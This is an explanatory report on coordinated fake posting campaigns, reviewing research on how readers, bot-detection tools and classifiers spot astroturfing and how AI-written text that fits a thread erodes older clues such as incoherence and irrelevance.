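# How AI-written text affects ordinary readers' ability to spot coordinated fake posting

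## Coordinated posting campaigns and what a reader sees of them

In coordinated inauthentic posting, one operator secretly directs several accounts that misrepresent who is behind them. The operator usually wants to make an opinion look more widespread than it is. A campaign is all the accounts and posts that an operator directs towards one such aim. An ordinary reader is someone who sees posts in a feed or thread and has no analytic tools or platform data. An invented example shows the difficulty such a reader faces. A town council proposes to close Mill Road to cars at weekends, and six comments appear under the local newspaper's story.

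| Time | Account | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 9:04 | Corner Bakery | Saturday is a third of our week and most of it arrives by car. |
| 9:11 | tomh_88 | Where are people meant to park? The station car park is full by ten. |
| 9:40 | Lena Ortiz | As a resident of twelve years, I warmly welcome this proposal, which will bring cleaner air and safer streets. |
| 10:02 | Graham W | My mother walks with a frame. She can't manage it from the ring road. |
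| 10:15 | millroad_mum | Two near misses outside the school last term. Close it. |
| 10:41 | Sal D | They tried this in the next town and two shops shut within the year. |

Four of the six accounts oppose the closure. But tomh_88, Graham W and Sal D are the same man, and the owner of a private car park on Mill Road pays him to comment. Without him, the count is two to one in favour. His comments respond to the story, differ from one another, and are more than half an hour apart. If anything in the thread sounds artificial, it is the sentence from Lena Ortiz, a real resident who drafted it with a chatbot because English is her third language.

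Graham W is a persona, an invented identity that an account presents, including its profile, history and writing style. The car park's owner is astroturfing, which means faking widespread, spontaneous public support or opposition. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 received a flood of letters opposing a tax rise on alcohol. He reportedly answered that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf", the latter being a brand of artificial turf.

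Platforms and researchers mostly use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which Facebook introduced in 2018, but they disagree about what it covers. *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, reserves the term for sophisticated operations in which false identities are central. Murero (2026), in *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, uses a broader definition that includes real accounts if someone passes off their coordinated activity as independent expression. If the car park's owner had paid three real residents to comment as though unprompted, Murero's definition would cover it and Meta's probably would not, although readers would get the same wrong idea of how many people object.

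Such differences affect how platforms handle campaigns. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against the Hong Kong protests. Google and Twitter classed it as an influence or information operation, while Reddit noticed that it was low-quality and one-sided but saw no breach of its rules.

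### AI text, automation and secret coordination

People who call an account fake may mean that an AI system wrote the text, that software runs the account, or that somebody secretly coordinates it with others. These are separate questions, and the answers differ among the accounts in the Mill Road thread.

Lena Ortiz used a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but she runs her own account and speaks for herself. The bakery's account is a bot, meaning an account whose posts are partly or wholly automated, because it automatically publishes a list of the day's bread every morning. The baker typed the comment about Saturdays, though. Only the hired commenter is running a campaign, and he wrote all three of his posts by hand, with no software beyond a browser.

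Real cases vary in the same way. *X under Musk's leadership* lists bots, human-assisted accounts and accounts that people run entirely by hand among the tools of information operations. At the other extreme, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, so the answer to all three questions is yes for that network.

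It is less clear how often coordinated accounts are also automated. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared users' degree of coordination with their scores from Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account is, and found almost no correlation. *X under Musk's leadership* describes strong overlap as frequent and cites this result as an exception. Errors in the Botometer scores may partly explain the result. Schoch, Keller and colleagues note in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) that the validity of bot-detection methods is disputed, and random error in a score pulls any correlation towards zero. The British result is therefore weak evidence that automation and coordination are generally unrelated, but it is still a good reason not to use a bot score as a test for campaigns.

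Coordination can also be innocent. Suppose millroad_mum commented under her own identity because a parents' group had openly asked its members to. Mannocci and colleagues give larger examples, such as sports fans, activists, and the small investors who organised on Reddit in January 2021 to push up the price of GameStop shares. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok reserved seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of going. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated that as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook's users. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) observes that people can even act in similar ways without arranging it. Murero therefore asks for evidence both that the contributions are connected and that somebody conceals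 or misrepresents the connection. Much of what looks like proof of a campaign shows only that the contributions are connected.

Coordinated posts can mislead readers even when they are true. The station car park on the thread may well be full by ten. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) point out in *When Detection Fails* that the sentiment in an astroturfing campaign need not be false, and that the deception lies in the apparent crowd. A fact-checker could confirm all three of the hired man's comments and leave the reader just as misled about local opinion. Platforms say they don't judge campaigns by content. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) bases takedowns on behaviour rather than on who the actors are or what they say.

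### One post, one account, many accounts

Evidence of a coordinated campaign comes at three levels. The first is a single post, including its wording, its claims and how well it fits the conversation. The second is the account's history, which shows its age, what it has posted about before and when it posts. The third is patterns across accounts, such as the same sentence posted under several names or a dozen profiles that stop posting on the same day. How much of this evidence a person can see depends on their access to the platform's data.

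| Level of evidence | Ordinary reader | Researcher | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| One account's history | Whatever the profile shows, if the reader opens it | Public posts with their times, where data access allows | Public activity plus registration details |
| Many accounts | Only what happens to fall in the same thread or feed | Public posts in bulk, where data access allows | Activity across the service, plus shared phone numbers and network addresses |

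The bottom row matters most because coordination is a relation between accounts. A reader who clicks on Graham W's profile might find a thin history, but so do plenty of real people's profiles if they rarely comment. Knowing that he, tomh_88 and Sal D registered from one phone would settle the matter, but only the newspaper's comment system could have that information. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) makes the same observation about the 1,140-account network on X, whose members may look normal individually but behave strikingly alike when compared.

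Researchers see more of a campaign than readers do, but less than the platform does. Schoch and colleagues could study 46 astroturfing campaigns largely because Twitter had published the accounts it removed. They linked any two accounts that posted or reposted an identical message within one minute, which no reader scrolling a feed could do. But they couldn't observe the operators. Mannocci and colleagues note that actions are typically visible, while actors and their intent can stay hidden, so an outside analyst has to infer purpose from behaviour. The platform has more information about the accounts, such as phone numbers, but those don't reveal a motive either.

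### Why campaigns used to give themselves away

A signal is anything observable that is more or less common in campaign posts than in independent ones. Readers have traditionally had four signals to look for. Incoherent posts don't make sense as language or as argument. Irrelevant posts ignore the story or comment they appear under. Duplicate posts repeat the same text under several names, and near-duplicates change a few words. Bursty timing means many posts in a short time, followed by a quiet period.

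All four are closely tied to the cost of labour. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) collected press reports on Russian operations, in which writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced about 5 to 25 posts an hour. Dividing pay by output gives a cost of 6 cents to $1.91 per human-written post, with an expected value of 44 cents. Because the pay and output figures come from fragments in a handful of news stories, Musser treats them as a wide range.

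Accounts, by contrast, were cheap. According to the University of Cambridge's price index, the text-message verification needed to open a new account cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain over the year to July 2025. A hundred original comments would cost $44 at Musser's average, while verifying a US account to post them would cost 26 cents. The two figures come from different years, and verification is only part of what a convincing account costs, but a wide gap would remain even after large corrections. An operator could easily buy enough accounts to look like a crowd, but giving each one something different and relevant to say was expensive.

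So operators economised on the writing. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between large paid teams and crude automation, which meant pasting the same message from account to account or varying it by mechanical rules. Users could easily spot the crude methods once they had seen several examples. Mechanical variation can also garble a sentence, and a comment vague enough to reuse under many stories seldom responds to any particular one. Foreign writers could get the language wrong in other ways. According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), some operations were discovered because a persona used slang that a real member of the community would not.

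Paid teams cut corners as well. One Russian group, Cyber Front Z, expected 200 comments per shift. Schoch and colleagues explain the result with principal–agent theory, which deals with people who hire others to act for them. The organiser wants persuasive, varied posts, but the hired writer wants to get through the shift, knows how little effort went into each persona, and can count on the organiser not checking closely. This explains why writers copied text, and why the campaigns that Schoch and colleagues studied posted mostly in office hours and less on days off, unlike ordinary users.

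LLMs make new posts cheap to write. Musser estimated that a machine-written post cost about a cent, even at 2023 prices. *Generative propaganda* found that a site with ties to Russia published more, and on a wider range of topics, after it adopted AI tools. Cheap text removes the reason to paste the same post repeatedly, but it has less effect on when the people running a campaign work.

### How to score a guess

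A signal is useful only if it separates campaign accounts from the rest, and counting accounts is the easiest way to show how well it does this. Suppose a discussion has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to a campaign. The base rate, the share that belongs to a campaign before anyone looks at a signal, is 10%. Suppose also that the test applied to these accounts is about as good as the one-minute matching rule was on the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, where Schoch and colleagues caught more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary ones.

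| | Campaign | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 891 | 911 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of fake accounts that the test flags, here 80 of 100. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, here 80 of 89, or 90%. The likelihood ratio is the share of campaign accounts that show the signal divided by the share of independent accounts that show it. Here that is 80% divided by 1%, so a campaign account is 80 times as likely as an independent one to show the signal. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* that misses let harm grow, while false alarms erode users' trust.

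Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to the campaign, the same test would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so most of the flagged accounts would be ordinary users. In a sample split evenly between campaign accounts and ordinary users, roughly as in Schoch and colleagues' comparison, precision would be close to 99%. Researchers often balance samples this way because it makes the groups easy to compare. Nobody knows the base rate for a given thread. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly one in five accounts in some election discussions are bots, but that figure includes automated accounts whether or not they belong to a campaign.

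The meaning of "no better than chance" also depends on the base rate. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. If a fraction *b* of the items are fake and a person who can't tell them apart says "fake" at random with frequency *q*, their expected accuracy is *bq* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*). When *b* is one half, this is 50% whatever *q* is. With one fake in ten, someone who tosses a coin still gets 50%, but someone who says "fake" a tenth of the time gets 82%, and someone who never says it gets 90% without catching any fakes.

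Dawkins and colleagues asked 250 people to sort tweets into human-written and AI-written. Those who saw text from a model given extra training on real tweets were right 54% of the time. Suppose readers were 54% accurate on both kinds of tweet, and one in ten posts in their feed came from such a model. Out of 1,000 posts, they would correctly identify 54 as AI-written and mistake 414 human posts for AI. Fewer than 12% of the posts they labeled AI-written would actually be AI-written, compared with 10% of posts chosen at random.

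## What makes people suspect that an account is fake

People who suspect that an account is fake seldom leave a record of it. One exception is the query log of Botometer, a program that estimates how automated a Twitter account is. Members of the public could enter an account's name and get a score between 0 (human-like) and 1 (bot-like). In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed the queries from September 2020 to June 2023, when Twitter's tighter limits on data access halted the service.

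### Which accounts people look up

Most of the 251 million queries in the log came from researchers and developers running long lists of accounts through the program, so Elmas filtered them out. The first filter dropped every user who had ever sent more than 500 queries in a day, which removed 2% of the users and 97.5% of the queries. Another dropped anyone who had sent more than ten queries with a median gap of under ten seconds, which is too fast for a person to read the results. Elmas then counted repeated lookups of one account by one user on the same day as a single check, leaving about 1.18 million checks of some 835,000 accounts. The cut-offs are judgement calls, and the strictest alternative would discard more than half of these checks, but the main findings did not change direction under any of the fourteen combinations Elmas tried.

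A check is only indirect evidence of suspicion, since the log doesn't record why anyone made it. Some people were clearly looking up themselves. After a lookup, users could label the account a bot, a human or a "cyborg" (a mix of the two) and give a reason. In most of the 5,710 responses, users chose "human", often with an explanation that amounted to "this is me". But self-checks can't account for most of the data. Even if each of the 138,933 users left after filtering had looked up one account of their own, those would make up only a sixth of the accounts in the study. Botometer also scores automation, not coordination, so a check mostly shows that someone wondered whether software runs an account.

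Elmas compared the accounts that people checked with a large sample of accounts that were tweeting over much the same period.

| | Accounts people checked | Tweeting accounts in general |
|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| 30 days old or younger | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median number of tweets to date | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| Default handle (a name plus a long string of digits) | 9.6% | 8.8% |
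| Empty profile description | 14.2% | 17.8% |

The accounts people checked were less likely than average to be new or to have an empty profile, and only slightly more likely to have a default handle, even though people commonly associate all three traits with fake accounts. Twitter advised readers not to assume that an account with a peculiar name must be a bot.

These comparisons partly reflect visibility, because people can only check accounts they come across, and they are more likely to come across one with many followers and years of posts. So a reader who sees an old account and a new one side by side won't necessarily find the old one more suspicious. Visibility may also affect the near-equal figures for default handles. If accounts with those handles reach fewer people, as seems likely, an average share of checks would mean the handle does raise suspicion somewhat.

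Subject matter made a larger difference. Political, promotional, cryptocurrency and giveaway terms were between about 2 and 13 times as common among the checked accounts as in the comparison sample, depending on the topic and on whether Elmas counted words or hashtags, in profiles or in tweets. Fans of Korean pop music, who post heavily, repetitively and under pseudonyms, were rarely checked. Elmas takes this as a sign that people suspect accounts more for what they advocate than for how automated they look, but concedes that Botometer's mostly English-speaking users may rarely encounter those fans. Recent activity also played a part. On the day of their first check, 23.9% of accounts appeared in a 1% sample of all tweets, compared with 16.5% on other days picked at random. People seem to react to something the account has just posted, though an account is also easier to notice when it is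 posting.

Of the accounts that people checked with Botometer, 16.5% scored 0.8 or higher, which researchers conventionally read as bot-like, and 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower, which they read as human-like. The bot-like share is low for accounts that people suspected, but the query log has no scores for accounts that nobody checked, so we can't tell from it whether people did better than picking accounts at random. Botometer also makes mistakes.

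Suspicion is more informative when many people share it. Elmas looked separately at 801 accounts that at least five users had checked on a single day. Of these, 28.3% scored as bot-like. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of the 801, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general, and the difference remained after adjustment for Botometer score, followers and political content. Suspensions are useful evidence because they don't come from Botometer, but users who suspect an account may also report it and so help get it suspended.

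Crowds also check accounts for other reasons. The largest crowd, 217 users in one day, checked Elon Musk's account while his legal dispute over the number of bots on Twitter was in the news. Thirty-six users checked an academic's account, which scored 0.11. In January 2023, by contrast, people checked 212 accounts that looked nearly identical and mostly had default handles, which suggests that people were comparing the accounts with one another. Those 212 make up about a quarter of the 801, so the crowds' good results may be partly due to one bot hunt. Across all the accounts in the study, the rank correlation between the number of checks and the score was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

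### The reasons people give

The feedback form gives more direct evidence of what people look for. Elmas had an LLM sort the explanations into one or more categories each, and two other models sorted a sample of 120 in largely the same way. The table lists the main reasons for a verdict of "bot" or "cyborg" and the minimum a person would have to look at to notice each one.

| Reason | Share of "bot" verdicts | Share of "cyborg" verdicts | What a person must look at |
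|---|---|---|---|
| Posting rate | 15.3% | 22.3% | The account's history |
| Political content | 12.9% | 28.7% | One post |
| Repetition | 12.0% | 13.5% | Several posts |
| Coordination with other accounts | 11.1% | 26.6% | Several accounts |
| Oddities in the profile | 8.2% | 18.1% | The profile |
| The account declares itself a bot | 7.5% | 0.8% | The profile or one post |
| Timing | 6.4% | 17.7% | The account's history, with times |
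| Spam, scams or adult content | 6.0% | 18.6% | One post |

Repetition and timing both appear in this list, and coordination is listed as a separate reason. But Elmas's published categories don't include incoherent text or replies that ignore the subject. People may still notice these things. Somebody who saw a garbled advertisement may have complained about spam instead, and a post that makes no sense may be enough to convince a reader that an account is fake without using software. *Misinformation on social media*, a doctoral thesis by Wischnewski (2022), cites a study with nearly the opposite result, in which users relied mostly on content, including random or nonsensical posts, advertising and poor language.

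The people who filled in the form are also unusual, because they knew about Botometer, used it, and then volunteered an explanation. The log ends seven months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so almost all of it records what people looked for when machine-written posts were mostly crude and a campaign could not easily have had an LLM write its posts.

### Suspecting the other side

Political content ranks second among the reasons for judging an account to be a bot, even though having political opinions isn't evidence that an account is automated. People may have had good grounds to expect bots in political arguments, or they may have been calling their opponents bots. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations by showing the same material to supporters of both parties.

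In July 2020 Wischnewski and three colleagues asked 151 Americans to rate 24 invented Twitter profiles from 0 (certainly a bot) to 100 (certainly a human). They had varied how often each profile posted, what it posted and its picture to make six look automated, six look human and twelve look ambiguous. Half of the profiles in each group supported the Democrats and half the Republicans.

| Design of the profile | Average rating when it shared the participant's politics | Average rating when it opposed them | Effect size *d* |
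|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-like | 39.7 | 31.6 | 0.38 |
| Ambiguous | 57.4 | 52.4 | 0.28 |
| Human-like | 76.6 | 70.4 | 0.30 |

The effect size *d* here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. Values around 0.2 to 0.5 usually count as small to medium. Wischnewski had expected politics to matter only for the ambiguous profiles, because the theory of motivated reasoning is that people reach the conclusion they want when the evidence allows it. But the bias was about as large for profiles that were clearly human-like or bot-like. Politics moved the ratings by 5 to 8 points, much less than the profiles' design, which made human-like profiles score about 38 points higher than bot-like ones.

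The bias was also stronger among participants who already knew about social bots and among those who spent more time on social media. Once the analysis included these and other personal characteristics, there was no significant bias across the sample as a whole. The abstract of *Disagree?* (2021) therefore limits the finding to users who are more familiar with bots. Knowing about bots did not protect people from partisan judgement and may have made it worse. Wischnewski suggests that experienced users sometimes say "bot" to express disagreement. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since it only recorded where people put the slider.

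A larger set of studies found the bias in ordinary samples. In *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) first had 491 Americans rate liberal and conservative tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Republicans gave the liberal tweets an average of 3.69, compared with 3.17 from Democrats (*d* = 0.46). Democrats gave the conservative tweets an average of 4.39, compared with 3.82 from Republicans (*d* = 0.49). Both groups rated the conservative tweets as more bot-like than the liberal ones, but the difference was large among Democrats and very small among Republicans. The two sets of tweets may have differed in how artificial they sounded, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Democrats were more biased. Comparing the two parties' ratings of the same tweets is more reliable.

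For the next study, Schweitzer and colleagues replaced the invented tweets with real ones. Eight came from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll factory that posted under false identities around the 2016 US election, and eight from accounts that Botometer scored as very probably human. The paper calls the Russian tweets bot tweets, but the agency had staff who wrote posts, so "campaign tweets" is more accurate. The 498 participants rated the campaign tweets at 4.26 on average and the ordinary tweets at 3.29. The gap between the parties was the same for both kinds, about 0.3 points. Participants therefore picked up on a real difference in the Russian posts, but their ratings were also partisan. The study used only eight tweets of each kind, chosen by keyword, so it is weak evidence of how well readers detect campaigns.

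The gap between Democrats and Republicans was widest in a case that participants knew from the news. Democrats put the likelihood that bots posted the thousands of pro-Trump tweets calling the 2020 election fraudulent at 59 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Republicans put it at 43 (*d* = 0.64). The parties did not differ significantly on pro-Clinton tweets disputing the 2016 result.

In a more recent study with similar findings, *Not our kind of crowd!*, Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025) surveyed 452 Twitter users and then asked 619 people to tell human profiles from bot profiles. Partisan leanings explained systematic errors in the experiment, and the survey suggests that people tend to associate the dangers of bots with their opponents. For example, the online appendix reports that Republicans agreed more than Democrats that people create bots to influence Democrats, with average ratings of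 3.88 and 3.19.

Readers who believe that a bot wrote something can dismiss it. In their last study, Schweitzer and colleagues showed 500 people a tweet praising a politician from the opposing party and told a random half of them that a bot had posted it. Those told it was a bot trusted the message less, at 1.72 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.02 for the others. They had also just seen a screenful of identical copies of the tweet, so some of the drop may be a reaction to visible copying. It would be sensible to distrust a message for that reason, but it is a problem when people apply the same distrust to a real person who disagrees with them.

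### Nine million accusations

People often publicly accuse other users of being bots. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". Two annotators labelled 2,000 of the replies, and a language model trained on those labels identified about 9 million that made this accusation.

What people meant by calling an account a bot changed around 2017. Before then, the words they used most similarly to "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine", and users typically drew accusations by posting repetitive messages such as "follow me i follow you" or by sending stock customer-service replies. Afterwards, the most similarly used words included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that provoked an accusation concerned political debates, and several of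 the others consisted of people calling each other bots.

Assenmacher and colleagues compared the number of accusers with the Botometer score for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused of being bots. The rank correlation was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 from 2017 on, so in the later period the number of accusers was almost useless for predicting automation.

That figure probably understates how often accusers were right. In more than a third of the direct accusations, the original tweet or account was missing because someone had deleted it or Twitter had removed it, so accounts that Twitter had removed for being fake could not be scored. Botometer would also give a low score to a paid commenter who types everything by hand, even if the accuser was right to be suspicious. Still, these problems would have to be very large to turn 0.08 into a useful signal.

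Among 2,670 pairs of American users, most of the accusers leaned left and most of the accused leaned right. Partisan bias may explain some of this pattern, but Schweitzer and colleagues note that political bots have mostly targeted conservative networks and causes, so left-leaning users may also have had more real bots to accuse. The accusations alone can't show how much of the pattern is bias. The experiments are better evidence of that because everyone in them judged the same posts.

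Partisan suspicion also makes the Botometer log harder to interpret. The University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) reported that participants in Wischnewski's research mostly used bot-detection software to confirm an opinion they had already formed. If Botometer's users did the same, they checked a disproportionate number of political accounts partly because they disagreed with them.

### What people notice only after they start looking

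The people who gave reasons on Botometer's feedback form were already curious enough to look an account up, so their reasons may describe what they found on inspection rather than what they first noticed. Several of the most common reasons depend on an account's history or on comparing posts or accounts, and most readers are unlikely to check these until something has made them suspicious.

Readers may suspect an account simply because they disagree with it. On the Mill Road thread, a supporter of the closure has a reason to check the profiles of the four accounts that oppose it, three of which (tomh_88, Graham W and Sal D) belong to the hired commenter. An opponent is more likely to wonder about Lena Ortiz, whose comment also sounds artificial, and to leave those three alone. Neither reader starts with any evidence of coordination, and the supporter checks the hired commenter's accounts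 only by chance.

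## Incoherent and irrelevant text

Readers on either side of an argument can notice when a comment makes no sense or has nothing to do with the story above it. Incoherence and irrelevance are therefore fairer grounds for suspicion than disagreement, and a reader can see them in a single post. They also used to be reasonably good evidence of fake posting, because comments produced cheaply in bulk often had one fault or the other.

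### How automated posts used to go wrong

Each of these invented comments could have appeared under the Mill Road story.

| Method | Invented comment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | As a taxpayer I am sick of Council Proposes Weekend Closure Of Mill Road. Share if you agree! | The program pasted the headline into a gap meant for a noun |
| Word substitution | Small stores on this highway will go beneath inside a year. | The program swapped words one at a time in "Small shops on this road will go under within a year" |
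| Poor translation | This closing is for the cat, again the council has no plan. | "For the cat" is a literal rendering of a German idiom for "pointless" |
| Early language model | I have parked on Mill Road for years and parking is the problem. The problem on Saturdays is the river, which my son also closed. | Each phrase more or less follows from the last, but the subject drifts |

A templated comment contains nothing specific to the story except the words inserted in its gap. Operators could avoid clumsy joins by leaving out the gap, but then the comment had to be vague enough to fit any story ("So true, thank you for sharing this!"). *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes older bots as using simple replies, many hashtags and repetitive positive words.

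Word substitution fails because a program that looks up one word at a time can't recognise "go under" as an idiom. Literal translation makes the same mistake with whole phrases, and a human writer with weak English can make it too. Early language models used the preceding words but kept track of them poorly over more than a sentence or two, so a comment could move from parking to rivers through steps that each looked plausible.

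Irrelevance was probably a better clue than bad grammar. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes an experiment by Dugan and colleagues in which participants tried to find where a text switched to machine writing. They found the exact point only 23.4% of the time, and irrelevant content and common-sense errors were more reliable clues than grammatical errors. That makes sense, because real people often make grammatical mistakes in online comments. They also comment on stories they haven't read, so irrelevance didn't prove that a comment was fake.

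### Replies written with the thread as input

At each step of a reply, an LLM calculates how probable every possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given all the text so far, and picks from the likelier ones. If the text so far includes the news story and the comments beneath it, the probability of a whole reply of *n* words is

P(reply | thread) = P(w₁ | thread) × P(w₂ | thread, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | thread, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

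Suppose the model is answering tomh_88, who asked where people are meant to park, and has written "They could use the". The next word might be "multi-storey", which suits both the sentence and the thread. "River" would be grammatical but has nothing to do with parking, and "quickly" would break the sentence. A model that predicts the next word well gives both a low probability in the same calculation, so a single change in technique removes two signals, bad grammar and irrelevance.

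Older methods usually produced text that was either coherent or relevant, but not both. A paragraph copied from a real person is fluent but seldom fits a new thread, while a fill-in-the-blank template can mention the right subject but often comes out garbled. Hired writers could manage both, at a cost Musser estimated at about 44 cents per post.

A reply that fits the thread can still be wrong about Mill Road. A model given only the story and a few comments may invent a multi-storey car park that the town doesn't have. Only a reader who knows the town would notice, and a hired commenter from elsewhere could make the same mistake.

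Readers already had trouble recognizing text written by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell its tweets from those of real Twitter users.

### What 250 people made of AI-written tweets

Dawkins and colleagues ran a more detailed test with newer models. They started with 11,000 real tweets written before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama to generate 505,159 artificial posts on the same topics. Some of the models were standard releases, and others had extra training on ordinary tweets to make their style closer to the platform's.

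The researchers compared the AI tweets with the human ones using an effect size called the rank-biserial correlation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI tweet has more of some feature than a randomly chosen human tweet, minus the probability that it has less. Zero means no difference, 1 means that the AI tweet always has more, and −1 means that it always has less. Dawkins and colleagues treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect.

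| Feature | Standard GPT-4o | Adapted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | +0.92 | +0.05 |
| Length | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | +0.11 |
| Contractions | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Hashtags | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters relative to lower case | −0.15 | −0.18 |

The standard model's tweets were too long, had far too many emojis and rarely addressed anyone. A post can have all these faults of style and still be coherent and relevant. Adaptation made most of the differences negligible, but capital letters stayed about as scarce as before, and hashtags went from too many to too few. A reader who had learned to associate hashtags with AI would therefore have been misled.

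Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people in the United States for the reader study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of these, 130 sorted a mixture of real tweets and tweets from the standard GPT-4o, and the other 120 sorted real tweets and tweets from the adapted version. Each person saw 30 tweets, half of them artificial, in five groups of six, with one topic per group. The most accurate 5% earned a bonus.

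Two of the artificial tweets were attention checks containing phrases that only a chatbot would use, a slip that has exposed some real campaigns. Ninety-four of the 250 participants labelled at least one of these as human-written, and the researchers discarded all their answers. The remaining participants correctly labelled 61.2% of the tweets in the standard model's set and 53.9% in the adapted model's, excluding the attention checks. The difference between the groups is too large to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.0007).

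Without the two check tweets, each participant judged 15 human tweets and 13 artificial ones, so answering "human" every time would have been right 53.6% of the time. Readers of the adapted model's tweets did almost exactly that well. The 61.2% for the standard model's tweets is also low, considering how much that model overused emojis. With an effect size of 0.92, the two sets hardly overlap in emoji use, and a simple cut-off on emojis would have sorted more than 80% of such tweets correctly.

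Participants did know about the emojis, at least as a group. In written comments, they said they expected AI tweets to overuse emojis and hashtags, to be formal, neutral and grammatical, and to have generic content. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that these expectations helped people judge tweets from the standard model but misled them about tweets from the adapted one.

It is unclear whether the 94 discarded participants should have been kept. If they were clicking without reading, the researchers were right to drop them. But people also skim real comment threads, and including the 94 would probably have lowered the averages. On the other hand, readers of a real thread can see the conversation around a post and open the account's profile, which the participants could not do.

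### Software on the same kind of posts

The adapted model may have left traces that human readers missed. Dawkins and colleagues also tested automated detectors on sets of text that were half human-written and half AI-written.

| Judge | Standard GPT-4o | Adapted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| A detector trained on tweets from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |

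GPTZero went from excellent to useless, and three free detectors scored under 52% on the adapted model's tweets. The detector in the last row did better because the researchers had trained it on examples from the adapted model. When they trained it on the standard model's tweets instead, it scored 50.5% on the adapted model's. An operator has no reason to publish an adapted model, so outsiders will seldom have examples from it to train a detector on.

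Even 71.6% overstates how useful the trained detector would be. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of human tweets, it caught 13% of the adapted model's tweets. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 100 of them from that model, it would catch 13 of the model's posts and wrongly flag 9 by real people.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) reached similar figures with a different method in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*. They had nine freely available models imitate the replies of real users on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell the imitations from the originals. The classifier was at least 87% accurate in the basic set-up and 70–80% accurate on the best imitations. The most persistent differences were in emotion and social language. Models tuned to follow instructions also wrote fewer toxic replies than real users did. Most of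 the nine models were small by current standards, but the one large model was not consistently more convincing.

This finding doesn't help a reader much. A shortage of insults is measurable over thousands of replies, but the politeness of a single comment says little about whether it is fake.

Trokhymovych and colleagues argue that earlier detectors were trained on unrealistic examples, mostly paraphrases of existing posts. They had AI models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in discussions those users had joined, based on each user's earlier writing. They then trained detectors on real and imitated messages in 17 languages. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random AI message a higher score than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. On users not included in the training data, their best detector reached 0.97,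 against 0.60 to 0.70 for existing detectors.

The same approach did less well on single posts from real bots. When Trokhymovych and colleagues tried it on the AI-driven network of 1,140 accounts on X, no version scored above 0.72. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised the best result to 0.99, and 20 posts were enough for about 0.97. Averaging works because random errors cancel out. If the errors on different posts were independent, 20 posts would have given about 0.995 (assuming that scores follow a bell curve), so an account's posts presumably share some quirks. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that the test was fairly easy. The accounts date from an early stage of AI text generation, and researchers had found them because their own messages exposed them.

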